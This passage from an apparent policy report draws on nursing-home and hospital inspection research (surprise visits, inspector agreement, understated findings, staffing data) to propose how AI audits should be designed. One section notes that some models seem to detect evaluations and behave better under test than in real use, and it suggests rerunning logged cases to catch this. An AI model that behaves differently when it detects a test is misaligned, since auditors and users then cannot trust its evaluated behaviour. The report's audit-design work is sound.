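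*Unannounced, compared with announced inspections* (Klerks, Ketelaars and Robben, 2013) reports a literature search that found only three relevant articles, and an exploratory study in which Dutch nursing homes had an unannounced inspection followed by an announced one. The unannounced visits did not reveal more risks or different ones, but they gave better insight into the quality of care. Announced visits were better for assessing how a home was organised and whether it had the conditions for good care.

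The order of the visits makes the comparison harder to interpret. A home could have fixed problems after the first visit, which would leave fewer to find on the second, but inspectors could also have returned knowing more about where to look, which would lead them to find more.

*Unannounced versus Announced Hospital Surveys* (Ehlers, Simonsen and colleagues, 2017) reports a stronger test, a randomised trial in 23 Danish public hospitals. The researchers gave every hospital a date for a meeting with inspectors and led it to expect the inspection two days before the meeting. The inspectors came when expected at 11 hospitals and about three months early at the other 12.

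Teams of one doctor and one nurse checked 113 indicators, taking 16,202 measurements in all. Hospitals fell short on 4.0% of measurements in unannounced visits and 3.5% in announced ones. After adjustment, the difference was 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance.

Ehlers and colleagues designed the trial around an expected difference of five points, and their results rule out a difference that large. But the 95% confidence interval allows for unannounced visits finding up to 2.5 points more non-compliance, which would be an increase of about 70% on a rate of 3.5%. The difference was therefore small in absolute terms, but surprise visits might still find many more of the rare failures.

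The hospitals also had little reason to prepare. The researchers had agreed that results would stay private and not affect accreditation. Many Danish doctors saw accreditation as an administrative burden, so managers who expected a visit may have done nothing special. Participation was voluntary for most hospitals, and the standards were fairly easy to meet.

An earlier Australian study suggests that notice can matter. *An empirical test of short notice surveys in two accreditation programmes* (Greenfield, Moldovan and colleagues, 2012) tested short-notice visits at 20 healthcare organisations and seven general practices, all volunteers. According to Ehlers and colleagues, the results indicated that more organisations would fail with short notice than had failed at their previous inspections.

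The differences were larger in Finnish food production, according to *Factors affecting effectiveness of food control inspections in food production establishments*. Inspectors gave the top grade, A, in 50.6% of announced inspections and 37.8% of unannounced ones, and a C in 6.5% and 16.2%. Poor grades for hygiene in food storage were about nine times as common in unannounced inspections, and those for work clothing about eight times. Notice probably matters most for such things because a manager can tidy a storeroom or hand out clean overalls in a morning.

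These figures do not come from a randomised trial, however. If inspectors tend to arrive unannounced at businesses they distrust, those visits would find more problems even if notice made no difference. Dairies went against the overall pattern and received slightly more A grades in unannounced inspections.

### Why hospitals can improve when surprise finds nothing extra

American hospitals provide evidence that an inspection can affect patients even when nobody expected it that week. *Patient mortality during unannounced accreditation surveys at US hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) compared Medicare patients admitted to 1,984 hospitals during the week of an unannounced Joint Commission visit with those admitted in the three weeks before or after.

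In inspection weeks, 7.03% of patients died within 30 days of admission, compared with 7.21% in the surrounding weeks. The adjusted difference was 0.12 percentage points, or about 290 fewer deaths among the 245,000 patients admitted in inspection weeks. The drop was larger in major teaching hospitals, at 0.38 points. To check whether chance could explain the overall result, the researchers randomly assigned false inspection dates 1,000 times. The real drop was larger than 99.5% of the resulting changes.

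The patients in the two groups were similar, and hospitals did not admit fewer people during a visit. But the researchers found no significant change in infections with *C. difficile*, a bacterium that often spreads in hospitals, or in other safety measures. Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, a Harvard Medical School article about the study, reports the researchers' view that clinicians may have been more vigilant because inspectors were watching. This explanation is plausible but untested, because nobody measured vigilance.

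Ehlers and colleagues asked whether inspectors in Denmark find more problems when they arrive without notice, while Barnett and colleagues asked whether American patients do better in weeks when inspectors are present. If staff become more careful as soon as an inspector appears, inspectors will see that behaviour on both announced and unannounced visits. The findings could then be the same for both, even though staff behave differently the following week.

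An American nursing home can lose residents, money or its place in Medicare after a bad inspection, whereas the Danish trial carried no such consequences.

A pilot of AI audits could easily repeat the Danish result. If a regulator recruited volunteers and promised that the findings would have no consequences, deployers would have little reason to prepare for announced audits. Unannounced audits might then seem to add nothing, and the regulator might wrongly leave them out of a compulsory scheme with fines.

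The Dutch study suggests that auditors could split their work between announced and unannounced visits. They could announce a visit to examine policies, contracts and training, which managers and engineers need to be available to explain, and check how staff use the system on a separate surprise visit. The Danish inspectors reported no shortage of time, staff or data when they arrived early, which suggests that surprise visits can be practical, at least in a well-run public hospital.

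### What an AI deployer could change during an audit

The closest parallel to extra nurses is extra human reviewers. Suppose a bank uses AI to recommend loan refusals, and four employees, each working 40 hours a week, review 800 of them weekly. That gives them 12 minutes per case. For the week of the audit, the bank brings in four more reviewers, which raises the time to 24 minutes. The auditor accurately records careful reviews, but the following week the time per case falls back to 12 minutes.

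A deployer could also change the system itself, like the hospital in the earlier example that resets its alert threshold before an audit. In 2015, American regulators accused Volkswagen of cheating on emissions tests. The company had fitted diesel cars with software that detected a test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. A deployer could similarly give the auditor's account a more cautious version of its AI system than its customers use.

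The simplest way to game an audit is to choose which cases the auditor sees. Suppose a hospital's AI system makes a serious error in 8% of cases overall but only 2% on its best ward. An auditor who draws 50 cases at random from the whole hospital has less than a 2% chance of seeing no errors. If the hospital supplies 50 cases from its best ward, that chance is about 36%.

Deployers might also take on less work during an audit, much as nursing homes admit fewer residents during inspections. An employer could postpone its most difficult round of hiring until after the audit, so that its reviewers had fewer applications to read while auditors were present.

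No study has yet measured how often deployers do any of these things. Evidence from nursing homes and hospitals suggests auditors should expect some change even at honest organisations, because people take more care when someone is watching.

### Past cases and ordinary users

Auditors can avoid relying on what they see during the visit by drawing cases from old logs or by testing the system through the same channel as ordinary users.

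| Change during the audit | Drawing cases from past logs | Testing as an ordinary user |
|---|---|---|
| Extra reviewers | Shows how long reviews took in other weeks, if the logs record it | Reaches the usual reviewers, if the test takes place outside the audit |
| Special configuration | Shows which settings real users had, if the deployer kept them | Reaches the version that real users get |
| Hand-picked cases | Lets the auditor choose the cases | Lets the auditor write the cases |

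Logs usually provide far more cases, and using them doesn't require deceiving the deployer's staff. They can also help an auditor measure the effect of the audit itself. The auditor could compare review times, overturned decisions and settings during the visit with those from randomly chosen earlier weeks, much as Chen and Dillender compared inspection days with other days. In the bank's case, a jump in review time from 12 minutes to 24 would show that the audit week was unusual. The auditor should then ask why, because reviewers may have slowed down just to explain their work.

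Testing as an ordinary user is more useful when the logs are poor or the deployer controls them. It also lets an auditor try situations that rarely occur. To test a hiring tool for age discrimination, for example, an auditor could submit pairs of applications that are identical except for the applicant's age.

If the tool advances 40% of younger applicants and 30% of older ones, such a test would need about 350 fictitious applicants in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Hundreds of similar applications might alert the employer and would take up the time of staff who believed the applicants were real. The auditor would also see only the outcome, not whether software or a person made the decision.

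The Dutch Health Inspectorate piloted the use of "mystery guests", who visited homes for older people without revealing who they were. In *The use of mystery guests by the Dutch Health Inspectorate*, Adams, Paul and colleagues (2015) conclude that inspectors should analyse the ethics of the specific setting before using this method. *The value of experts by experience in social domain supervision* (2024) describes a later Dutch project in which people with intellectual disabilities acted as mystery guests to find out how accessible local social services were. They could notice barriers that a professional inspector might miss. Older applicants or people who use screen readers could similarly help test an employer's AI system.

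The method suits a bank's website or a recruitment portal better than an emergency department. A fictitious patient would take up a nurse's time while real patients waited, so a hospital audit should rely mainly on past cases and observation.

### When the model recognises the test

In nursing homes, only people can change their behaviour for an inspector, but with some AI systems, the model's behaviour may change too. In safety tests, some recent general-purpose models have shown signs of detecting that they were being evaluated. If a model behaved better in tests than in ordinary use, an audit could give a misleading result even if the deployer changed nothing for it.

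This concern applies mainly to general-purpose models that read instructions and documents. A simple formula that turns blood pressure and heart rate into a risk score gives the same score for the same numbers, whoever enters them.

Past cases help here because the model's original answers come from ordinary use. An auditor can give the same inputs to the same version of the model and compare the new answers with the old ones. Many models give varying answers to the same input, so the auditor should run each case several times. If the new answers are consistently more cautious, the model may be responding to signs of a test, or the deployer may have changed a setting. The auditor would need to rule out a changed setting before attributing the difference to the model. In either case, the auditor should judge the system by the answers that real users received.

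## Whether inspectors agree, and what they miss

Even when staff behave normally during a visit, a nursing home's result depends on who inspects it. Two teams can record the same number of deficiencies but cite different ones, or agree on every finding and both miss the worst problem. The evidence is fairly reassuring about the number of deficiencies, but less so about which ones inspectors cite and whether they catch the serious ones.

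### Two teams in one building

In *Reliability of the Nursing Home Survey Process*, Lee, Gajewski and Thompson (2006) had pairs of teams inspect Kansas nursing homes together, one team from the home's own region and one from outside it. Both teams saw the same information, so their disagreements came from how they interpreted it.

The teams generally agreed on how many deficiencies a home had. The intraclass correlation was 0.87 for all deficiencies and 0.76 for those graded G or higher. This statistic estimates how much of the variation in counts comes from differences between homes rather than between teams at the same home. If two teams found 8 and 8 deficiencies in one home, 3 and 4 in another, and 15 and 13 in a third, the intraclass correlation would be about 0.97, because the teams' counts differ by at most two while the homes differ by much more.

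But the Kansas teams often disagreed about which rule a home had broken, or about the scope and severity of the problem. Equal counts can hide this disagreement. In the home where both teams found eight deficiencies, if there were 180 rules and only four of the citations matched, each team cited four rules that the other did not.

| | Team B cites the rule | Team B does not |
|---|---|---|
| Team A cites the rule | 4 | 4 |
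| Team A does not | 4 | 168 |

The teams agree on 172 of the 180 rules, or 95.6%. Nearly all of that agreement concerns rules that neither team thought the home had broken. If each team had picked eight rules out of a hat, they would still have agreed on about 91.5% of the list on average. A statistic called kappa measures how far agreement exceeds this chance level:

*kappa = (0.956 − 0.915) / (1 − 0.915) = 0.48*

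Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. An AI audit firm could report 95.6% agreement between two auditors who shared only half their findings.

Lee and colleagues concluded that inspections are reliable in aggregate but only moderately reliable for individual citations. This matters less for a star rating, which adds up many findings, than for a fine that depends on one finding and its grade. Their study covered one state 20 years ago. The teams also worked side by side, so teams on separate visits would probably agree less.

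### Differences between states

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, found much larger differences between states. According to GAO's *Despite Increased Oversight, Challenges Remain* (2005), inspectors recorded actual harm or immediate jeopardy in about 6% of California's homes and 54% of Connecticut's between July 2003 and January 2005.

Nationally, the share of homes with such findings had fallen from about 29% in 1999 to 16%. Some of that decline came from a change in how inspectors graded rather than from better care. California's share had dropped by nearly 23 percentage points, and state and federal officials acknowledged that confusion about the meaning of "actual harm" had contributed. The Texas agency saw some real improvement, but it also believed that its many inexperienced inspectors were hesitant to cite actual harm.

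Large differences remain between states. CMS's *Fiscal Year 2026 (FY26) State Performance Standards System (SPSS) Guidance* (2026) gives the spread for standard inspections, excluding the most extreme states.

| Measure | State at the 10th percentile | State at the 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|
| Deficiencies per 1,000 beds | 48.2 | 130.6 |
| Inspections that found actual harm (G to I) | 3.0% | 23.7% |
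| Inspections that found immediate jeopardy (J to L) | 1.7% | 12.3% |

The higher state records under three times as many deficiencies per bed as the lower one, but it finds actual harm about eight times as often. Some of the wider gap in harm findings is chance, because serious findings are rare and small states do few inspections. The wider gap also fits the Kansas result, where teams agreed less about serious deficiencies than about the total number of deficiencies.

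Care may really be worse in some states. In August 2026, Talbot and colleagues reported that 63% of Texas homes had at least one finding of immediate jeopardy in three years, the largest share of any state. Texas homes may have become more dangerous since 2005, or the state's inspectors may have stopped hesitating to make that finding, and we can't tell which from the percentage alone.

States also send very different teams. Skinner and Stevenson (2025), in *Nursing Home Surveyor and Survey Team Characteristics Across States*, found that in 2023 the average standard inspection involved 4.6 inspectors in Connecticut and 2.0 in Kansas. Nurses did 94% of the inspection work in Louisiana and 18% in Colorado and South Carolina. The share of inspectors with at least four years' experience ranged from 18% in Kentucky to 72% in Michigan.

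Skinner and Stevenson did not test whether larger teams with more nurses find more serious problems, and they warn that their figures do not measure strictness. Texas is a counterexample to the idea that such teams find more, since it sent only 2.4 inspectors per standard inspection and nurses did 41% of the work, compared with 66% nationally. Politics may also matter. *Comparative effectiveness analysis of Medicare dialysis facility survey processes* cites research that found states with Democratic governors enforced nursing home standards more strictly.

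### What federal teams found when they checked

In a comparative inspection, a federal team visits a home that the state has just inspected. This helps to show whether differences in recorded deficiencies come from bad care or strict inspectors. In 34% of these visits between 1998 and 2000, the federal team found serious deficiencies that the state had not recorded. The share fell to 22% over the next two years and rose to 28% between 2002 and 2004.

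Some of those problems may have begun after the state's inspectors left, so GAO examined 73 comparative inspections in five large states, using federal inspectors' notes on whether each problem had existed during the state's visit. States had missed at least one serious deficiency in 18% of these comparisons, ranging from 8% in Ohio to 33% in Florida.

GAO's *Addressing the Factors Underlying Understatement of Serious Care Problems* (2009) reports that the national rate of understatement, in which inspectors miss a serious deficiency or grade it too low, was about 15% for 2002 to 2007. About 70% of comparative inspections found at least one missed deficiency at level 2, just below actual harm.

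Seven states had no missed serious deficiencies in those years, but most were small. A state with two comparative inspections a year would have had 12 in six years. Even if its inspectors missed something serious 15% of the time, it would have a 14% chance of showing no misses in those 12.

In a 2003 review, GAO reread inspection reports from 76 homes that had harmed residents in the past but whose latest inspection had recorded no harm. It concluded that about 40% of the homes had harmed residents again. The reports described severe weight loss, serious pressure sores and repeated falls that broke bones. Inspectors had documented these problems but rated their severity too low.

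### Fewer checks in 2026

Federal law requires CMS to check at least 5% of the homes that states inspect each year. According to CMS's *Guidance for Federal Monitoring Surveys (FMS)* (2026), the agency cut the base for that calculation by about 10% for fiscal year 2026 because a government shutdown had delayed federal inspectors' travel. It still requires 695 checks of health inspections, but only 180 must be comparative.

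On the other 515 visits, federal inspectors may accompany the state's team and coach it. This could improve the team's work, but GAO pointed out that state inspectors may be more attentive when a federal inspector is there. These visits are therefore weak evidence of what the team would have missed on its own. In Texas, which has about 1,200 homes, CMS has to do only ten comparative inspections.

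Federal inspectors give priority to homes with signs of trouble. That makes sense for protecting residents, but it means the rate of missed deficiencies cannot be applied to homes in general. The federal team can also be wrong, and a state has one chance to challenge its findings.

CMS has cut oversight before, reducing the Special Focus Facility programme from 152 homes in 2013 to 62 in 2014. GAO found that CMS had not monitored how this and other changes might affect its ability to assess quality.

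### Why inspectors understate problems

In 2008, GAO sent questionnaires to inspectors and state agency directors, and 2,340 inspectors and 50 directors replied. CMS has changed its inspection method since then, but several of the causes the respondents described could affect any audit.

Inspectors did not always know what counted as harm. CMS's guidance excluded failures that had only "limited consequence" for a resident, and one director was unsure whether this exclusion covered dehydration that a hospital had reversed. Forty-four percent of directors said confusion over actual harm led to understatement at least sometimes. Some inspectors complained that different supervisors wanted different amounts of evidence for a serious finding.

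Among inspectors, 46% also said that weaknesses in the inspection method, such as too many tasks, led to missed or wrongly identified deficiencies. Nearly two-thirds of directors said inexperience contributed at least sometimes. In the nine states with the most understatement, 29% of inspectors said their initial training had not taught them to grade deficiencies properly, compared with 16% in the ten states with the least. This comparison is stronger evidence than opinions alone because it links inspectors' answers to what federal teams found, but it does not prove that more training would solve the problem.

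Some understatement was deliberate. In five states, 40% of inspectors reported at least one practice of not citing certain deficiencies. Seven directors said pressure from the industry or legislators may have compromised inspections.

The Center for Medicare Advocacy, a group that represents Medicare patients, describes a 2007 study in which researchers watched inspectors work. In 18 of 24 homes, inspectors left out deficiencies that the researchers thought they should have cited. Some inspectors believed that discussing a problem with the home's staff was enough. Trainees argued for higher severity grades but gave way to experienced colleagues. Proposals to grade a deficiency G tended to attract more questions.

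A team has a reason to be lenient if it expects to defend every serious finding but never a lenient one. Supervisors reviewed serious findings more often than minor ones, although GAO found that inspectors most often understated the minor ones. Homes can dispute a deficiency, but a resident's family cannot appeal when inspectors miss one. Homes got findings removed or reduced about 37% of the time, according to *New York Times* figures from 18 states quoted by the Center for Medicare Advocacy.

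AI audits could easily have the same bias. A bank will read a draft report closely and object to anything damaging, while the people it refused loans will probably never see the draft. An audit regulator could compensate by reviewing a random share of clean reports as carefully as it reviews critical ones.

Grades that are too low can also reduce later scrutiny by letting a home qualify for the shorter inspection. Kauffman (2026) reports in *Ten Iowa care facilities cited for abuse have federal 'gold trophy' status* that ten eligible Iowa homes had been cited for violations involving resident abuse in 2025 or 2026. Abuse findings should still trigger the full inspection, but families may see the icon marking these homes as high performers.

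### How CMS scores the inspectors

CMS now scores each state agency on how well its findings match those of comparative inspections. A finding of immediate jeopardy is worth three points, actual harm two, and a level 2 deficiency one. The state gets full points for recording a similar problem at the same grade or higher, half for a lower grade, and none if it missed a problem it should have found.

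Suppose a federal team finds one case of immediate jeopardy, one of actual harm and three level 2 deficiencies, worth eight points in all. The state also found the immediate jeopardy (three points), graded the actual harm as level 2 (one point) and recorded two of the three level 2 deficiencies (two points). It scores six out of eight, or 75%. A state meets the target if it scores at least 80% across its comparative inspections or does well enough on at least 75% of the individual inspections.

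CMS counts state and federal findings as different if they cite the same rule for different problems. For example, the state might cite a home for failing to prevent falls, while the federal team cites the same rule because residents had wandered off. An AI regulator would need to make a similar distinction, since two auditors could both mark "human oversight" as inadequate for unrelated reasons.

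A state could miss a case of immediate jeopardy and still score 80% if it matched the other 12 of 15 points. CMS also ignores deficiencies that only the state found, so a state loses no points for citing too much.

A separate measure gives each state up to 150 points, mostly for how its deficiency counts compare with other states'. Any state with fewer than 120 must look into the reasons with CMS. LeadingAge (2026) worries that inspectors will treat the measure as a quota, although CMS says it is not one. Comparing states also cannot expose a mistake that nearly all of them make.

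### Missing a problem and misjudging it

An inspector can fail to record a serious problem because the sample leaves out the resident who has it, or because the inspector sees the resident and decides that nothing serious is wrong. A larger sample makes the first kind of failure less likely, but not necessarily the second.

Suppose an AI system makes a serious error in 2% of cases and an auditor draws cases at random. The chance that a sample of *n* cases contains at least one serious error is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

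| Cases in the sample | Chance of including at least one serious error |
|---|---|
| 30 | 45% |
| 150 | 95% |

An auditor who checks 30 cases is more likely than not to see no serious errors. An auditor who checks 150 and finds none can be about 95% confident that the true rate is no higher than 2%.

These figures hold only if the auditor recognises every error. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the chance of catching at least one error in a sample of 150 cases falls from 95% to 78%. If the auditor's definition excludes this type of error, the chance is zero for a sample of any size. For example, a hospital auditor who counts only deaths as serious will never report a patient who survived with brain damage, even after reading every record.

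Nursing home inspectors check small samples of residents. In a home with 80 residents, four of whom have received seriously bad care, a random sample of 18 has a 65% chance of including at least one of the four. With a sample of nine, the chance would be 39%, so CMS's shorter inspections, which use smaller samples, are more likely to miss bad care. Inspectors should do better than random sampling because they pick residents who show signs of poor care, but that works only when there are signs to notice.

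The Kansas study mainly tested judgement, since both teams had the same information. Comparative inspections test both luck and judgement, because each team chooses what to examine. Federal reports partly separate the two by recording whether the state should have cited a problem and whether it should have given a cited problem a higher grade.

A second auditor helps more when auditors miss problems by chance than when they share the same mistaken standard. If two auditors each have a 30% chance of missing a problem through bad luck, and they sample independently, both will miss it only 9% of the time. But if both learned the same mistaken definition of harm, the second will repeat the first one's mistake, and their perfect agreement will wrongly appear to confirm the result.

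### Broad standards or detailed rules

John and Valerie Braithwaite argued in *The Politics of Legalism* (1995) that writing more precise rules, the obvious remedy for disagreement between inspectors, had made American nursing home inspections less consistent. At the time, Australia judged homes against 31 broad standards, while the United States had hundreds of detailed federal rules, plus state rules. The Braithwaites found that Australian inspectors agreed with each other more than American inspectors did.

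Their explanation is that inspectors cannot keep hundreds of rules in mind, so each one concentrates on a few familiar rules, and these differ between inspectors. One bad event may also break several rules, and each team has to choose one. Australian inspectors had few enough standards to consider every one, and they discussed the evidence for each rating. Each detailed rule may be clearer than a broad standard, but an inspection that uses hundreds of them can still be less reliable overall.

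The Kansas results fit this account, because the teams agreed more on how much wrongdoing there was than on which rule it broke. American inspectors also complained about the length of their instructions. GAO reported that the guidance on each of two standards was more than 50 pages long, and one inspector called the whole document "a tome".

But Australia's consistency may have come from other differences between the countries as well as from its standards. Australia had fewer inspectors to train, and American homes faced heavier legal penalties, which gave them more reason to contest a vague finding.

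Broad categories can also make inspectors seem to agree more than they do. If one inspector finds untreated pressure sores and another finds dehydration in a different resident, both record a failure under a single standard for health care, though they would disagree under separate rules. The home still gets a useful warning, but neither inspector has confirmed what the other saw.

More guidance can sometimes help. The dialysis paper cites research finding that greater federal guidance improved the consistency and performance of inspection agencies. In GAO's questionnaire, 5% of inspectors found the guidance on pressure sores insufficient after CMS had rewritten it, compared with 21% for the guidance on pain management, which CMS had not yet revised. Inspectors may be asking for clearer instructions, not necessarily longer ones.

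More structure does not guarantee accuracy either. CMS tested an inspection method in which software guided inspectors through structured interviews and a larger sample. All eight state directors who had started using it expected it to make inspections more consistent, but only three expected it to reduce understatement. An independent evaluation found that inspectors cited more deficiencies with the new method, but did not find an improvement in accuracy.

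Inspectors who agree with one another under broad standards can still all be wrong. By 2016 Australia had replaced the 31 standards with an accreditation scheme with 44 expected outcomes. Assessors that year found that Oakden, a South Australian facility for older people with dementia and severe mental illness, met all 44. In 2017 the state's chief psychiatrist reported serious failures of care there, including abuse.

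### What this means for AI audit checklists

An AI audit checklist could have the problem the Braithwaites described. Suppose a hospital must show that a nurse can override its AI system, that nurses have completed training, that a policy names the person responsible, and that the software records each review. The hospital could meet all four requirements even if its nurses approve every recommendation without reading it. A broad standard, such as "nurses exercise independent judgement over the system's advice", addresses that concern directly, but two auditors may apply it differently.

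Detailed rules make sense for facts that an auditor can measure, such as whether the alert threshold matches the approved setting or whether the hospital has kept six months of logs. Broad standards are better for questions such as whether human review works. There should be few enough of these standards for the auditor to rate each one and give reasons, so that a missing finding reflects a decision rather than an oversight.

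Auditors should probably also discuss their ratings before settling them. *How hospital survey teams function*, a study of English hospital inspections, cites evidence that letting inspectors discuss and align their views can increase reliability. However, the trainees in the 2007 study dropped their higher grades after similar discussions. Each auditor could first record a rating privately, so the regulator could see how often discussion changed ratings and in which direction.

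The Australian result may not apply if competing firms do AI audits. Australia's inspectors worked for one government programme and could develop a shared understanding of each standard. Firms that train their auditors separately might interpret the same standard differently, and deployers could then hire the most lenient firm. Regular joint training on the same past cases would reduce this risk, but only if the firms had to attend.

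### Do AI auditors agree?

No known study has compared the findings of two audit firms that independently examined the same deployed AI system. Published audits of hiring tools differ too much in their data and methods to substitute for such a comparison.

The closest large set of audits comes from the EU's Digital Services Act. Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must pay for an independent audit every year. The audits cover duties such as explaining how recommendation algorithms work and reducing "systemic risks", for example to children or elections. The auditor's conclusion on each duty is "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative". The platforms published the first reports in late 2024.

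Several firms have therefore judged compliance with the same legal duties, but usually on different platforms. In the first round, EY audited Facebook and Instagram, KPMG audited TikTok, and FTI Consulting audited X. If one firm gives its client a positive result for explaining recommendations and another gives its client a negative one, the second platform may have worse explanations, or the second auditor may be stricter. There is no way to tell which without a second audit of either platform. Comparing California with Connecticut raises the same problem.

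The law leaves auditors plenty of room to differ because it sets no numerical target for how far a platform must reduce a risk. Platforms also tell their auditors which benchmarks they use to monitor their own compliance, so two audit firms may start from different measures of success. One firm could rate a practice "positive" while another rates much the same practice "positive with comments".

Researchers could partly check auditors' conclusions by comparing them with the European Commission's own decisions about the same duty in the same period, much as GAO compared federal and state findings. In December 2025, for example, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaches that included a misleading verification badge and a poor public archive of advertisements. But the Commission investigates platforms it already suspects, so the comparison would not show how often auditors are wrong in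 general.

A better test would be to have two firms audit the same randomly selected platforms without seeing each other's work. Auditing every platform twice would double the cost, but even a few duplicate audits a year would show whether firms disagreed mainly about facts or about what the law required.

### What rerunning the software can settle

If an AI system always gives the same output for the same input, two auditors who rerun the same stored decisions will get identical results, so they cannot disagree about whether the system flagged a particular patient. They can also rerun every decision from the past year, which removes the risk that a small sample will miss a rare output.

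Rerunning a decision does not show whether it was right. Suppose a hospital's system is meant to flag patients who are about to deteriorate. One auditor counts patients who moved to intensive care within a day and finds the system missed 5 of 50, or 10%. Another counts every patient who needed an emergency call and finds it missed 20 of 80, or 25%. Both use the same outputs and calculate correctly, but they define deterioration differently.

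Auditors can also agree on the numbers but disagree about the verdict. Suppose a bank's system approves 62% of applicants from one group and 51% from another. An auditor who requires the lower rate to be at least 80% of the higher one will pass the bank, because 51 is 82% of 62. An auditor who allows a gap of no more than ten percentage points will fail it. A third may want to compare only applicants with similar incomes, and must first decide which differences in income and credit history are fair to adjust for.

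A regulator can prevent some of these disagreements by fixing the definitions, the groups to compare and the pass mark before the audit. That would make auditors more consistent, but if the regulator chose a bad definition, every auditor would make the same mistake. Auditors would still have to use judgement to rate severity in many cases. A delayed alert might cause one patient an extra hour of discomfort and deprive another of the chance of effective treatment, yet the log could look the same for both.

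The quality of human review is even harder to agree on. Two auditors can agree that a loan officer spent 40 seconds on a case and accepted the system's recommendation, but one may see a careless approval and the other an experienced officer handling an easy application. They could resolve some of this disagreement by giving officers old cases in which the recommendation was clearly wrong and counting how many of the errors the officers caught.

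A regulator could measure how much auditors' judgement varies by giving two of them the same logs, interviews and test results, as the Kansas researchers did with two teams. It should report separately how far the auditors agree on the number of failures, on which failures they found, and on how serious each one was. For other deployers, it could send the auditors on separate visits, which would also show how much the result depends on where each one chose to look.

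## Staffing records and self-reported harm

Inspectors spend about one week a year in a nursing home. For the other 51 weeks, regulators rely on records that the home supplies. Staff hours come from payroll systems, which homes would keep anyway to pay people. Figures on falls, pressure sores and infections come from forms that staff fill in about their own residents. Federal auditors checked both and found that about 5% of registered nurse hours in the payroll data lacked proper support, while 43% of the serious falls they looked for were missing from the forms.

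### From self-reported staffing to payroll

Until April 2018, CMS rated each home's staffing on figures that the home supplied for the two weeks before an inspection. Nobody verified them, according to KFF Health News' *‘Like A Ghost Town’*, and a home that guessed when inspectors would come could add staff to improve its score. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 called for payroll data instead, and CMS began collecting them in 2016. When CMS switched its ratings to the new data, seven in ten homes had lower staffing than under the old method, with an average decrease of 12%.

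Exaggeration probably explains some of that drop, but not all of it. The old figures covered two weeks when homes tend to have extra staff, so even a home that reported honestly would have looked worse once CMS counted the whole year. David Grabowski, a Harvard health policy professor, gave both explanations in Vanderbilt University Medical Center's *New data reveals highly variable staffing at nursing homes* (2019). An industry association said comparing the two methods was like comparing Fahrenheit with Celsius.

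Grabowski had just studied the payroll data with Fangli Geng and David Stevenson. Their paper, *Daily Nursing Home Staffing Levels Highly Variable, Often Below CMS Expectations* (2019), covers 15,399 homes from April 2017 to March 2018. CMS calculates how much staffing it expects at each home based on how ill the residents are. Of the homes studied, 54% reached that level on less than 20% of days, and 91% reached the expected level for registered nurses on less than 60% of days.

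The expected level is a benchmark for ratings, so a home can fall below it without breaking a rule. The legal requirement is much lower. A home needs a registered nurse on duty for eight hours each day and some kind of licensed nurse around the clock. McKnight's reports in *‘Staggering’ 75% of nursing homes almost never meet expected RN staffing levels* that 96% of homes had a registered nurse on site for eight hours a day during 80% of the year.

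Daily records also showed differences that an average hides. *Payroll-Based Staffing Measures for Nursing Homes* (Williams, Zheng and White, 2019) found that total staffing was about 17% lower at weekends and registered nurse staffing 38% lower. Beechtree, a home in Ithaca, New York, with four out of five stars for staffing, had one aide for every 8 residents on its best-staffed day and one for every 18 on its worst.

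Payroll data also contain errors. They may omit salaried staff's hours beyond 40 a week, though Geng and colleagues point out that four in five nursing home employees are paid hourly. In June 2026, HHS OIG's *CMS’s Processes Were Not Effective in Ensuring the Accuracy of Staffing Information* estimated that homes had reported about 938,000 unsupported registered nurse hours for March 2024. These errors affected 42% of nurses but only 5% of hours, or about 18 hours per affected nurse that month. According to LeadingAge, the causes include meal breaks, training time, hours nobody worked, and nurses without a proper licence. Errors of this size could put a home on the wrong side of a cut-off, but they would not hide a home that ran with half the usual staff.

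### Do staff hours affect residents?

Accurate staffing data is of little use to a regulator unless staffing affects residents. KFF found that 27% of homes with low staffing had at least one finding of immediate jeopardy, compared with 10% of homes with high staffing. That gap is large, but adding staff might not close it. Poorly staffed homes may also have worse managers or less money. Inspectors read a home's staffing data before they visit, so they may look harder where staffing is low.

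To separate cause from correlation, researchers need staffing to change for a reason unrelated to the residents. This happened in Denmark after 1994, when the country began to offer parents up to a year of paid leave for each child aged eight or under, and many nurses took it. *The Returns to Nursing* (Friedrich and Hackmann, 2021) studies the effects.

Suppose two counties each have 100 nursing home nurses, of whom 40 have young children in the first county and 20 in the second. If a quarter of these eligible parents take leave, the first county loses ten nurses and the second loses five. Nurses' children should have no direct effect on how ill the residents are, so if deaths rise more in the first county, the loss of nurses is the likely reason. The researchers made this comparison across Denmark's counties and used records from before the programme to check whether the counties were already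 diverging.

Nurse employment in nursing homes fell by 10%, and deaths rose. Each 1% reduction in nurses raised one-year mortality among residents aged 85 and over by 1.9%, according to the publisher's summary in Medical Xpress, *Generous parental leave leads to staff shortages, nursing home deaths* (2021).

Hospitals lost an even larger share of their nurses, 15%. More heart attack patients were readmitted within 30 days, but the researchers found no evidence of more deaths. Friedrich and Hackmann suggest an explanation in their earlier working paper (2017). Doctors diagnose hospital patients, whereas nurses in Danish nursing homes outnumbered doctors by about 300 to one and were usually the people who noticed that a resident was getting worse. After the programme began, the sickest residents became less likely to go to hospital, and more residents died of heart and lung conditions that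 a hospital could have treated.

The effect may differ in size in the United States. Danish rules on pay and licensing made it hard to replace absent nurses, while an American home might hire replacements through an agency. Denmark also started with more nurses per resident. And suddenly losing experienced nurses could do more harm than hiring the same number of new ones would do good.

*Revisiting the relationship between nurse staffing and quality of care* (Lin, 2014) uses changes to staffing minimums in eight American states in 2000 and 2001. These changes forced some homes to hire whether or not their residents had become sicker. Registered nurse staffing had a large effect on quality, but Lin found no evidence of an effect for nurse aides, who do most of the washing, feeding and lifting. Simple comparisons between homes had understated the value of nurses, perhaps because homes with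 sicker residents hire more nurses but still have more bad outcomes. Friedrich and Hackmann think that studies of staffing laws may still underestimate the benefit, because the nurses homes hire to meet a minimum may be less able than those they already had.

Other research suggests that aides do matter. *Does Immigration Improve Quality of Care in Nursing Homes?* (Furtado and Ortega, 2022) found that immigration increases the local supply of nurse assistants and leads to fewer falls, fewer pressure ulcers and less use of restraints. The case for registered nurses is still stronger, because both Danish and American evidence supports it, while the two studies reach different conclusions about aides.

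### The staffing minimum that never took effect

In April 2024, CMS announced the first national minimum for nursing home staffing relative to the number of residents. Altarum's *Nursing Home Staffing Shortages and the New Federal Nursing Home Standards* gives the daily hours per resident:

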